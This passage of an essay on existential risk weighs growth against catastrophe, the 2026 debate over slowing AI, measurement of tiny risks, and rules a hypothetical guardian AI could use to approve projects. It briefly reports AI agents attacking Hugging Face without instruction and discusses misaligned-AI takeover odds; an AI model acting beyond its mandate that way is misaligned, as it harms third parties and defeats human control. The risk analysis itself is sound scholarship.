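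When people are poor, they accept new dangers in order to consume more, so risk rises at first and then falls as they get richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. Expecting growth also helps reduce risk, because people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it now.

Humanity can avoid an eventual catastrophe only if the curvature of the utility function is above 1. With log utility, where the curvature is exactly 1, people still gain enough from extra consumption as they get richer that the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t after t years, which is too slow to prevent a catastrophe.

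According to the December 2025 abstract of the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, a guardian would not have to choose between prosperity and survival.

### When speed makes things worse

The result depends on people responding sensibly to danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop them from buying the safety they want. A guardian might solve that problem by imposing the precautions itself, but it couldn't do much if the model's formula for risk were wrong. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, points out that there is little evidence for that model's formula, and that humanity's prospects depend heavily on two of its exponents even if everyone coordinates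 perfectly. The newer version uses a different formula with its own two exponents, α and β. If α were larger than β, growth would make the world ever more dangerous despite people's best efforts.

Faster progress can also fail to make humanity safer if some sources of safety don't speed up with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide the annual risk by (1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. If the risk starts at 1% a year and k is 0.5, the yearly risks add up to 0.02, a 2% chance of catastrophe over all time. If faster technological progress raises k to 1.5, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. People who want to slow AI down think safety research is in roughly this position, because they expect it to need time that more powerful computers can't entirely replace.

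A guardian could speed up some technologies and slow down others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of all research. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* recommends the same approach, called differential technological development. It's an obvious policy for a guardian, which could approve a vaccine this year and permanently refuse the pathogen tools. The general argument for growth is little help in deciding which projects to approve.

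A guardian would still have to consider what people would do instead of the thing it forbade. *Safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power. Demand for energy kept growing, so delaying reactors led people to burn more coal.

### Dangerous conditions and dangerous discoveries

The benefit of speed discussed so far comes from spending less time under background risk. Speed doesn't reduce the one-off risks of making discoveries. Suppose humanity has to make 100 discoveries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it. The total risk is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, whether the discoveries take ten years or ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk" and background risk "state risk". Acceleration that only makes the same experiments happen sooner doesn't change the transition risk.

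Hurrying can increase transition risk if people make more mistakes when they run many experiments at once. If the annual risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, faster growth raises transition risk, according to a passage from the 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The safest growth rate may then be limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

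A small example shows how these two risks set the pace. Let humanity make N discoveries at a rate of a per year, after which it is safe. It spends N/a years in danger, with a background risk of h per year. Let the annual risk from the experiments be b × a², so that doubling the pace quadruples it. Over the whole period the risks add up to roughly

hN/a + baN

This is smallest when a = √(h/b). With N = 100 and both h and b at 1 in 1,000, the best pace is one discovery a year, and the total risk is about 18%. If h is instead 1 in 100,000, the best pace is one discovery every ten years, and the total risk is about 2%, compared with about 10% at one a year. The guardian should never stop discovery altogether, but with the lower h it should spread the 100 discoveries over a thousand years instead of a hundred.

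### The case for slowing AI in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI systems, called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

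He thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it to make AI safer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his uses for that time, including more careful operations, better alignment with human values, more testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI.

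Amodei says that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers had little to study. In Binder's model, this means Amodei thinks s was low in 2023 and is high now. The h/(h + s) rule doesn't account for this change because it assumes a steady s. If safety research is slow today but will speed up once better models exist, a guardian that compares only this year's gain with this year's risk could launch too early.

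In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing development instead, by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", though never zero.

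Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the waiting period but thinks it is far too short. He works at the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI development predicts that the waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. He argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement, and he would pause AI research while governments negotiate one.

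Much of this dispute is about competitors. Amodei can't stop a foreign laboratory from launching something dangerous while Anthropic waits, so for him that danger is part of the background risk. A guardian with worldwide power could stop the laboratory, so it would face a lower h than any company or government and would have reason to wait longer.

### How fast AI safety improves

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says that no one has measured s, the productivity of safety research, in units of risk, and instead infers a rate from the AI Futures Project's judgements.

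The project's example starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it takes another 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If governments capped the risk that companies could take, the chance would fall to about 40%. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual scale. For the chance to fall from 75% to 40%, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later danger. That comes to 64% over a year, so s is about 1, ten times the rate in the examples above.

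Longer pauses at the same rate would give these results:

| Pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 18% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 3% |

On these figures, Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland is right that making it very small would take much longer. The risk would never fall below about 2.7%, because models that exist when the pause begins carry some danger during it. If research were half as productive, a one-year pause would leave a 57% risk instead of 40%.

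All of this depends on one group's judgements. Gan mentions a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk isn't enough to work out how quickly research would reduce it.

How people use a delay may matter as much as its length. Developing AI more slowly without learning anything only adds months of exposure to the models already in use. Gan also considers a laboratory that spends a year putting all its computing power into safety research. When it resumes development, its computing power has grown so much that it can follow the original schedule a year late with a quarter of the usual research share, and it puts the rest into safety. This plan leaves an 8% risk for the same year of delay, even if research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the fitted example. However,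 customers would get no service for 30 months.

### Which estimates would decide it

Binder's cut-off also equals 1 in (1 + s/h), so it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Because s is a continuous rate, s = 1 means the launch risk falls by about 63% a year.

| Background risk the technology removes | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 1,001 |
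| 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 100,001 |
| 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 100,001 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

For the launch of a superintelligence, h must exclude the risk from AI, provided the guardian can stop anyone else from launching one. Taking Ord's 1 in 10 for AI out of his total of 1 in 6 leaves about 7.4% per century, or 1 in 1,300 per year. Natural disasters contribute very little, less than 1 in 870,000 per year according to an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. The man-made risk is much more disputed. Ord's figure for nuclear war comes to about 1 in 100,000 per year, while one of his critics puts the annual risk of extinction from it at about 6 in a trillion.

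A guardian may not need exact values to decide whether to wait at all. With Ord's figures, a launch has a 10% risk and the other dangers amount to 1 in 1,300 per year. Waiting improves humanity's chances if s is above

(1/1,300) × 0.9/0.1 = 0.007

So safety research would have to lower the launch risk by only about 0.7% a year, for example from 10% to 9.93%. Anyone who thinks that AI is this dangerous and that research makes even modest progress should want the guardian to wait, unless the other dangers are much greater than Ord believes. At Gan's fitted rate, the guardian would wait almost five years, until the launch risk had fallen to about 1 in 1,300.

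Waiting is harder to justify when the launch risk is already small. If that risk is 1%, research would have to lower it by about 7% a year for waiting to make humanity safer. If the vaccine platform has a one-off risk of 1 in a million and removes a risk of 1 in 100,000 every year, the guardian should approve it at once, because a month's delay would add almost as much risk as the most thorough checks could remove.

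## Whether risks this small can be measured

The case for approving the vaccine platform at once depends on its one-off risk being about 1 in a million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, a year of checks that removed a tenth of it would prevent ten times as much risk as the delay added. The guardian can't observe how often disaster follows across a million worlds that adopt the platform, so it would have to estimate the risk some other way.

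### What a record of survival can prove

Humanity's long survival implies that natural risk is low, as Ord argued. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to calculate a maximum for the combined risk from all natural causes, including those nobody has thought of. They ruled out any constant annual risk that would have made humanity's survival very unlikely.

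If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, *Homo sapiens* would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would have been about 1 in 10, so the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* appeared 2 million years ago, and its chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 10 at an annual risk of 1 in 870,000, which gives a lower limit by the same test.

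Only survivors can do this calculation, which might bias it. If a species always needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientist would look back on at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous their world was. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested four models of this effect. In the simplest, a species has the same chance of developing science every year. Even if science would normally take far longer than humanity has existed, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, because the few species that develop science in a very dangerous world do so early. Suppose that extinction usually comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. The species that develop science will mostly have taken about 1,000 years, so a history of 200,000 years would still be extremely unlikely.

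The bias becomes severe only if science takes an almost fixed time to emerge, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million (they print 1 in 200 million). Anyone who believes humanity was that lucky can hardly rule out that science could have come early, which would have taken less luck. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Evidence from other species is less open to this bias and also fits the limits. *Homo erectus*, for instance, lasted over 1.7 million years.

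By the statistical rule of three, if something hasn't happened in n trials, its probability per trial is probably below 3/n, because a higher probability would have left less than a 5% chance of a clean record (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). For 200,000 years, that gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 per year. To show that the risk is below 1 in a billion per year, humanity would need 3 billion years without a catastrophe, which is 1,500 times as long as the genus *Homo* has existed. Even the looser of Russell's limits, 1 in 100 million, would take 300 million years.

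Airlines that fly 60 million hours a year accumulate 3 billion hours in 50 years, but the guardian can observe only one humanity, so it gains just one year of evidence each year.

This record covers only natural risks. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 81 years, which shows only that the annual risk of extinction from them is probably below 1 in 27. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. By that estimate, if 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. Modern conditions could also worsen natural dangers, for instance if a government mistook a small asteroid for a nuclear attack.

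### When the argument itself may be wrong

Without a record, the guardian would have to work out the risk from how the technology functions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any such calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

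P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. It looks very solid, so the guardian gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe would be just 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the analysts refined their work and lowered their figure to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

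A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Journals in one large medical database retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, but a statistical model estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals, where a slip can kill a patient, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. An argument with thirty steps and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake.

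Ord and colleagues distinguish between mistakes in the calculation, the model, and the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American physicists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

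Extra uncertainty about a reported risk of one in a billion tends to raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. If the reported risk were 99.9999%, uncertainty would tend to lower it. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the estimate in the example is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

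The harder question is how likely a catastrophe is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for illustration, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With a reported risk of 1 in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the formula gives:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
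| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A new toaster belongs in the bottom row because it wouldn't end the world even if its safety report contained a blunder. A superintelligence might belong in the top row. If the guardian would return to its earlier risk estimate on finding a flaw in an argument, then an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can lower that estimate by a factor of at most about 1,000. Such an argument can bring a risk of 1 in a million down to 1 in a billion. To bring a risk of 1 in 10 down that far, the argument would need less than a 1 in 100 million chance of being flawed.

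### How far estimates diverge

Competent people who study the same danger can arrive at very different numbers. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 1.7 million times the 5.93 × 10^-12 that one forum author calculates. Ord includes a permanent collapse of civilization and the forum author counts only extinction, but that difference can't plausibly account for the whole gap. Much of it comes from one of the forum author's assumptions, that a nuclear war that left the world short of food would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. With 1 in 1,000 instead, the estimate would be a thousand times higher.

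A reader complained that 5.93 × 10^-12 implied extremely high confidence. The author correctly answered that a person can be very uncertain and still have a low best guess. But to judge a one-off risk, the guardian needs the average of the probabilities it thinks possible, and the high ones contribute most to that average. If it gives Ord's figure a 10% chance of being right and the forum author's 90%, the average is 1 in a million per year, about 170,000 times the forum author's estimate.

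The guardian couldn't give a 10% weight to every alarming risk estimate, though, because then anyone could block a project by inventing one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers this objection and dismisses it for AI, arguing that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That answer works for AI, but not for a vaccine when the only argument that it's dangerous is far-fetched. In that case, the guardian would have to judge how good the argument is.

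A database compiled by Aird (2020) contains other large gaps between estimates. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics over a century at about 3%, while one of his critics puts the risk of extinction from them at 0.0002%. One paper's range for the annual risk from pandemics runs from 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 100,000, a factor of 5,000. Many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated that failures of alignment reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

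Specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range predictions, also disagree. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Their median estimates for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 12% and about 2%, respectively. A later exercise brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, at 0.12%.

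In the newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Superforecasters are now slightly more pessimistic than experts about a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. They put the chance at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%.

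The guardian couldn't settle forecasters' disagreement about extinction by trusting whoever had the better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* checked the 38 tournament questions that had been settled so far, and found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and views on existential risk. Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

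These disagreements do not always change the guardian's decision. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is 120,000 times Russell's looser limit, so a guardian using that limit would reject the launch of a superintelligence whichever group was right. Under Jones's cut-off of 4.9%, it would accept the launch if it used the sceptics' figure and reject it if it used the worried group's.

### Whether a more capable guardian would do better

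A guardian much more intelligent than people would make fewer mistakes and could check its models against far more evidence. That would be enough to measure some risks. For example, it could track every large asteroid, calculate the orbits and replace a vague probability of impact with a nearly certain yes or no. People can already give correct probabilities below 1 in a million for lotteries because they know exactly how a lottery works, and the guardian would understand many more things that well.

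AI may soon be better than the best people at ordinary forecasting too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that experts expect this within the next few years but disagree about how much it would mean. Forecasters learn from questions that get answered, so an AI could become very good at predicting elections and prices without getting any feedback on whether its one-in-a-billion estimates were ten times too low. Testing those estimates by the rule of three would take about 3 billion cases in which the event never happened, and success with lottery tickets or computer chips wouldn't show that the AI was equally reliable about engineered viruses.

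Greater intelligence wouldn't give the guardian a longer record of survival to learn from either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a machine, like a person, would have to correct for survivorship if the risk it was estimating could have prevented it from making the estimate. The guardian also couldn't avoid every mistake like Kelvin's by reasoning alone. It might have to run an experiment to discover the missing physics, and that experiment could be the dangerous activity it was trying to assess.

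The guardian's estimates could also all be wrong in the same way. A person who doubts a safety report can ask someone with different training, but if the guardian consults a thousand copies of itself, they will all have the same blind spots. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its training has left it unable to recognize some class of danger, that chance applies to all of its estimates for that class at once, and internal checking cannot remove it.

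### Why approved projects are riskier than they look

Even if the guardian overestimated risk as often as it underestimated it, the projects it approved would be more dangerous on average than it believed, because it would refuse the projects whose risk it overestimated and approve those whose risk it underestimated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose that people submit 2,000 projects. Half are fairly safe, with a true risk of 1 in 10 million each, and the other half are dangerous, with a true risk of 1 in 10,000. The guardian's limit is 1 in a million. It assesses all the safe ones correctly and 99% of the dangerous ones, but it overlooks something in the remaining ten and gives them 1 in 10 million as well. It then approves 1,010 projects. It thinks the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, but the true total is

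1,000 × 10^-7 + 10 × 10^-4 = 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. The ten misjudged projects account for ten-elevenths of it.

If the guardian knew its own error rate, it could correct for this. The projects it has rated at 1 in 10 million have an average risk of 0.0011/1,010, or about 1 in 920,000, which is above the limit. It should therefore refuse all of them, including the thousand safe ones, unless it can find a better test.

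A second, independent assessment would help a great deal. If it also missed 1% of dangerous projects, an average of only 0.1 projects would get through both, and the average risk would fall back to about 1 in 9 million. A second assessment would not reduce the risk if its assessor overlooked the same things as the first.

Applicants would make the problem worse. A company whose design failed could keep changing it until a version passed, perhaps only because its dangers were the hardest to see. If the company could also choose its assessor, it would have a reason to hire the most optimistic one.

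### Bounds, margins and rules without probabilities

One remedy, suggested in the proposal for tradable risk contracts, is to prove only that the risk is below some limit instead of estimating it exactly. This works best when similar events have already happened many times in nature. Suppose that viruses of some kind have passed from animals to people 1,000 times a year for 200,000 years. That is 200 million trials without human extinction, so by the rule of three the chance that one of them ends humanity is probably below 1 in 67 million. A laboratory that might leak an unmodified virus of this kind could use that limit, with some allowance for modern travel. The limit no longer applies once the laboratory alters the virus. For a technology with no counterpart in nature, the only indisputable upper bound may be too high to be useful.

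Another remedy is a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues describe what a margin should cover under the European code of practice for AI, including abilities that a model gains after testing, existing abilities that tests fail to reveal, and safeguards that people get around. If the guardian's estimates are usually right to within a factor of ten, it can make its limit ten times stricter. But covering the disagreement about nuclear war would require a factor of more than a million, which would amount to a ban on most projects. Margins also do little about blind spots. In the example of the 2,000 projects, the guardian gives the ten misjudged projects the same rating as the safe ones, so no change to the limit can separate them.

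Ord and colleagues recommend ways to find flaws in risk arguments. Separate groups can repeat a calculation or reach the same answer from a different theory. One team can try to show that a project is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally, and each can criticize the other's work. Two arguments can share a mistake, just as error-checking modules can. But suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and are independent except for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a shared mistake. The chance that both are flawed is still about 90 times smaller than the chance that a single argument is.

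Analysts can also check whether the same model correctly predicts small accidents. If a laboratory's model predicts one minor leak per decade and the laboratory has five, analysts have little reason to trust the model's estimate of pandemic risk.

Finally, the guardian could follow rules that don't require a probability. Aviation rules, for example, forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, and a guardian could similarly refuse any project in which one mistake could kill everyone. It could also use capability thresholds for AI. Checking whether a project follows such rules is easier than checking whether its risk is 1 in a billion, and the rules still give some protection when an estimate is badly wrong. But somebody has to decide which failures to consider. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system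 is safe enough to use. They say these arguments can't rule out unknown risks and so may create a false sense of safety.

Rules of this kind also can't weigh a project's dangers against the dangers of refusing it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* observes that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. A guardian that refuses a vaccine platform because nobody can measure its risk is still betting that the pandemics the platform would have prevented are the smaller danger.

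## What each answer would let a guardian permit

Two guardians could agree on every probability and still make opposite decisions about the same project, because they could use different rules for weighing risk against benefit.

### Three rules, and the price inside a cap

Call the guardian's list of approved projects, with their dates, a plan π. Let R(π) be the cumulative risk under that plan over a stated period, r_t(π) the annual risk in year t, and B(π) the expected benefits other than safety. A guardian that minimizes risk will

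minimize R(π)

B doesn't appear, so no benefit can make up for added risk. With an annual cap c, the guardian will get as much benefit as it can without exceeding the cap in any year:

maximize B(π), with r_t(π) ≤ c for every t

With a price λ on catastrophe, it will subtract the cost of the risk from the benefit:

maximize B(π) − λ × R(π)

Here λ is the benefit the guardian would give up to avoid one certain catastrophe. Measured in lives, it is about 8 billion if we count only people now alive, and 10^16 if we use Bostrom's estimate of future lives on Earth. The guardian would permit a project with a one-off risk q of catastrophe if the project's benefit is greater than λ × q.

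Any cap on risk that actually stops something also implies a price on risk. Engineers use this fact to plan space missions. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) simulated a rover landing on real Martian terrain. The planner had to minimize the drive from the landing site to the scientific targets while keeping the chance of a failed landing below a cap. Their method penalizes each failure and adjusts the penalty until the best plan meets the cap.

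With a cap of 1%, the penalty came to 725 metres of driving. Presumably no mission manager would give up a rover to save 725 metres of driving, so this cap was much too loose for this choice. Tightening it to 0.01% raised the penalty to 910 metres and lengthened the expected drive by less than 8 metres.

Economists call such a penalty a shadow price, and designers could use it to check a guardian's cap. Suppose the guardian may add a risk of 1 in a million a year, and many companies propose vaccines that each carry a risk of 1 in 10 million. It approves the ten that save the most lives. If the tenth saves 3,000 people and the best one it turns away would have saved 2,000, the guardian is treating extinction as equivalent to between 20 and 30 billion deaths:

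2,000/10^-7 = 20 billion

3,000/10^-7 = 30 billion

That is at least two and a half times the number of people alive. Designers who want the guardian to count only living people have therefore set the cap too low.

If only six companies apply, the cap stops nobody, so the shadow price is zero. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain that this is true of any limit that doesn't bind. The guardian would then have no reason to make those six vaccines safer, even if it could do so for almost nothing.

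A cap on risk and a penalty for risk can also give different results when the options are all-or-nothing. In the Mars simulation with a cap of 0.1%, no size of penalty produced a risk of exactly 0.1%. At a penalty of around 800 metres, the best landing site switched to a much safer one, and the risk fell to 0.016%. A guardian that has to approve or refuse whole projects would face many such jumps.

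Ono and colleagues say that people who run space missions usually want an explicit limit on the chance of failure. Before two rovers entered the Martian atmosphere, controllers checked whether the chance of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. In its account of the method, Tech Briefs points out that a penalty chosen arbitrarily in advance can't guarantee such a limit.

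Economists also haven't agreed on how much extinction risk is worth accepting for a given benefit. Jones's planner accepted a 4.9% chance of extinction in exchange for faster growth. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept an AI takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28%, and would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk.

### Three projects in a dangerous world

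Imagine a world of 8 billion people with a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which will stay at that level unless somebody lowers it. The guardian receives three applications:

- Project A has a one-off risk of 10^-10 and brings progress forward by one year. It makes people richer and gets them to the stars sooner, but doesn't bring safety any closer.
- Project B is a vaccine with a one-off risk of 10^-6 that will save 10 million living people.
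- Project C is a worldwide defence system run by a powerful AI. It has a 1% chance of destroying humanity when people switch it on, and otherwise cuts the background risk to 1 in a million a year.

| Rule | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict minimization | No | No | Yes, if the period is longer than 102 years |
| Astronomical-waste exchange rate | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10% budget, over 10,000 years | Only if C goes ahead | Only if C goes ahead | Yes |
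| Cap of 10^-6 on risk added in any year | Yes | Yes, exactly at the limit | No |
| Person-affecting view | Yes | Yes | No |

**Project A.** Under the astronomical-waste argument, a year's progress justifies a risk of up to 1 in a billion, and A's risk is a tenth of that. This risk amounts to 0.8 expected deaths among people now alive, so for them A is worthwhile if the extra year of progress saves one life. A strict minimizer would refuse A because it gives no weight to progress. It would approve if A also ended the dangerous period a year sooner, since that would remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, a million times what A adds.

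**Project B**'s vaccine saves 10 million lives, and its one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A guardian that counted only living people would still approve B if the risk were just under 1 in 800. But if humanity could have 10^16 future lives, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion of them, a thousand times as many as the vaccine saves.

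That refusal depends on humanity surviving long enough to have those lives. If the background risk stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected future is 10,000 years long. With 8 billion people living 80 years each, it contains 10^12 lives. B's risk would then lose a million lives in expectation, and a guardian on the total view would permit it. If C goes ahead and succeeds, the expected future grows to a million years, B's risk would lose 100 million lives, and the guardian would refuse it again. So the guardian can't judge the vaccine until it knows whether anyone will make the world safer.

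**Projects A and B under a budget.** Over 10,000 years, the background risk alone gives humanity a 63% chance of catastrophe. This is far above the 10% budget, so there is no room for A or B, however small their risks are. With C, the total falls to about 2%, which leaves ample room for both. (Over a million years, even C would leave the total far above 10%, and humanity would need further cuts in risk.)

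**Project C.** Humanity survives T years with probability e^(−0.0001T) without C, and 0.99 × e^(−0.000001T) with it. The two are equal when

T = −ln(0.99)/(0.0001 − 0.000001) ≈ 102 years

| Period | Chance of survival without C | Chance of survival with C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 years | 90.5% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 years | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 years | 0.005% | 89.6% |

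A guardian that minimizes existential risk over any long period therefore approves project C, which has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but refuses the vaccine, which has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The two decisions are consistent because C removes far more existential risk than it adds, while the vaccine doesn't reduce existential risk at all.

The annual cap would instead forbid C, because C's risk in the year of the launch is 10,000 times the limit. The years of safety that follow don't count, because the cap applies to each year separately. Yet C would bring the background risk down to 1 in a million, the level of the cap. The cap would permit a new kind of entertainment that added a risk of 1 in a million every year, although over 10,000 years it would add about the same 1% risk as C without making anyone safer.

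The person-affecting view also refuses C, though only just. Someone with 40 years left has an ordinary chance of dying of about 1 in 40 each year. Adding the existential risk, their life expectancy is

without C: 1/(0.025 + 0.0001) = 39.84 years

with C: 0.99/(0.025 + 0.000001) = 39.60 years

They lose about three months of expected life. They would accept a launch risk of up to 0.39%, or the full 1% if C also improved medicine enough to add three months to their lives. If superintelligence had already given people a life expectancy of 1,400 years, they would want C for their own sakes, because it would raise their expected remaining life from 1,228 years to 1,384.

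Even very slight concern for future people changes this verdict. C lengthens humanity's expected future by 980,000 years but takes a quarter of a year from each living person, so C is worthwhile if a year of a future person's life counts for more than one four-millionth as much as a year of a living person's.

### Each project or the world's total

The cap in the table applies to the risk the guardian adds. If it applied to each project separately, 100 projects a year at the limit would double the world's annual risk. If it applied to all projects together, approving the vaccine would use up the year's allowance, and the guardian would have to refuse a better vaccine a month later.

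One solution is to divide the allowance in advance, as aviation regulators did when they gave each of 100 failure conditions an equal share. But equal shares are wasteful when some projects need a hundred times more risk than others to do any good. The Mars planner could take more of its risk at the stages of the landing where that shortened the drive most. A guardian could similarly charge every applicant the same price per unit of risk, and raise the price when it expected applicants to request more risk than the total allowance. It might also reserve some of the allowance for emergencies.

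The guardian also has to decide what counts as added risk. When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues recommend that limits usually cover only the increase in risk. They want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they warn that if each company counts its competitors' future models as part of the existing danger, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A guardian that can refuse every company shouldn't let any of them count competitors' future models this way.

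The period over which the guardian counts risk also matters. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit on the harm an AI system causes within 12 months would fit the business cycle but miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. The guardian could avoid this by counting all the risk a project will ever create toward the year it approves the project. It would then make little sense to ignore the risk that a project like C will remove in later years.

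### Splitting a project to stay under the cap

A company whose project carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 could get it past a per-project cap by submitting it as ten smaller projects, each with a risk of 1 in a million.

Aviation regulators have dealt with similar problems. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guide to showing that aircraft systems are safe, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In one of its worked examples, seven different combinations of failures could cause the same catastrophe. The probabilities of all seven must add up to no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA also warns that meeting this number isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

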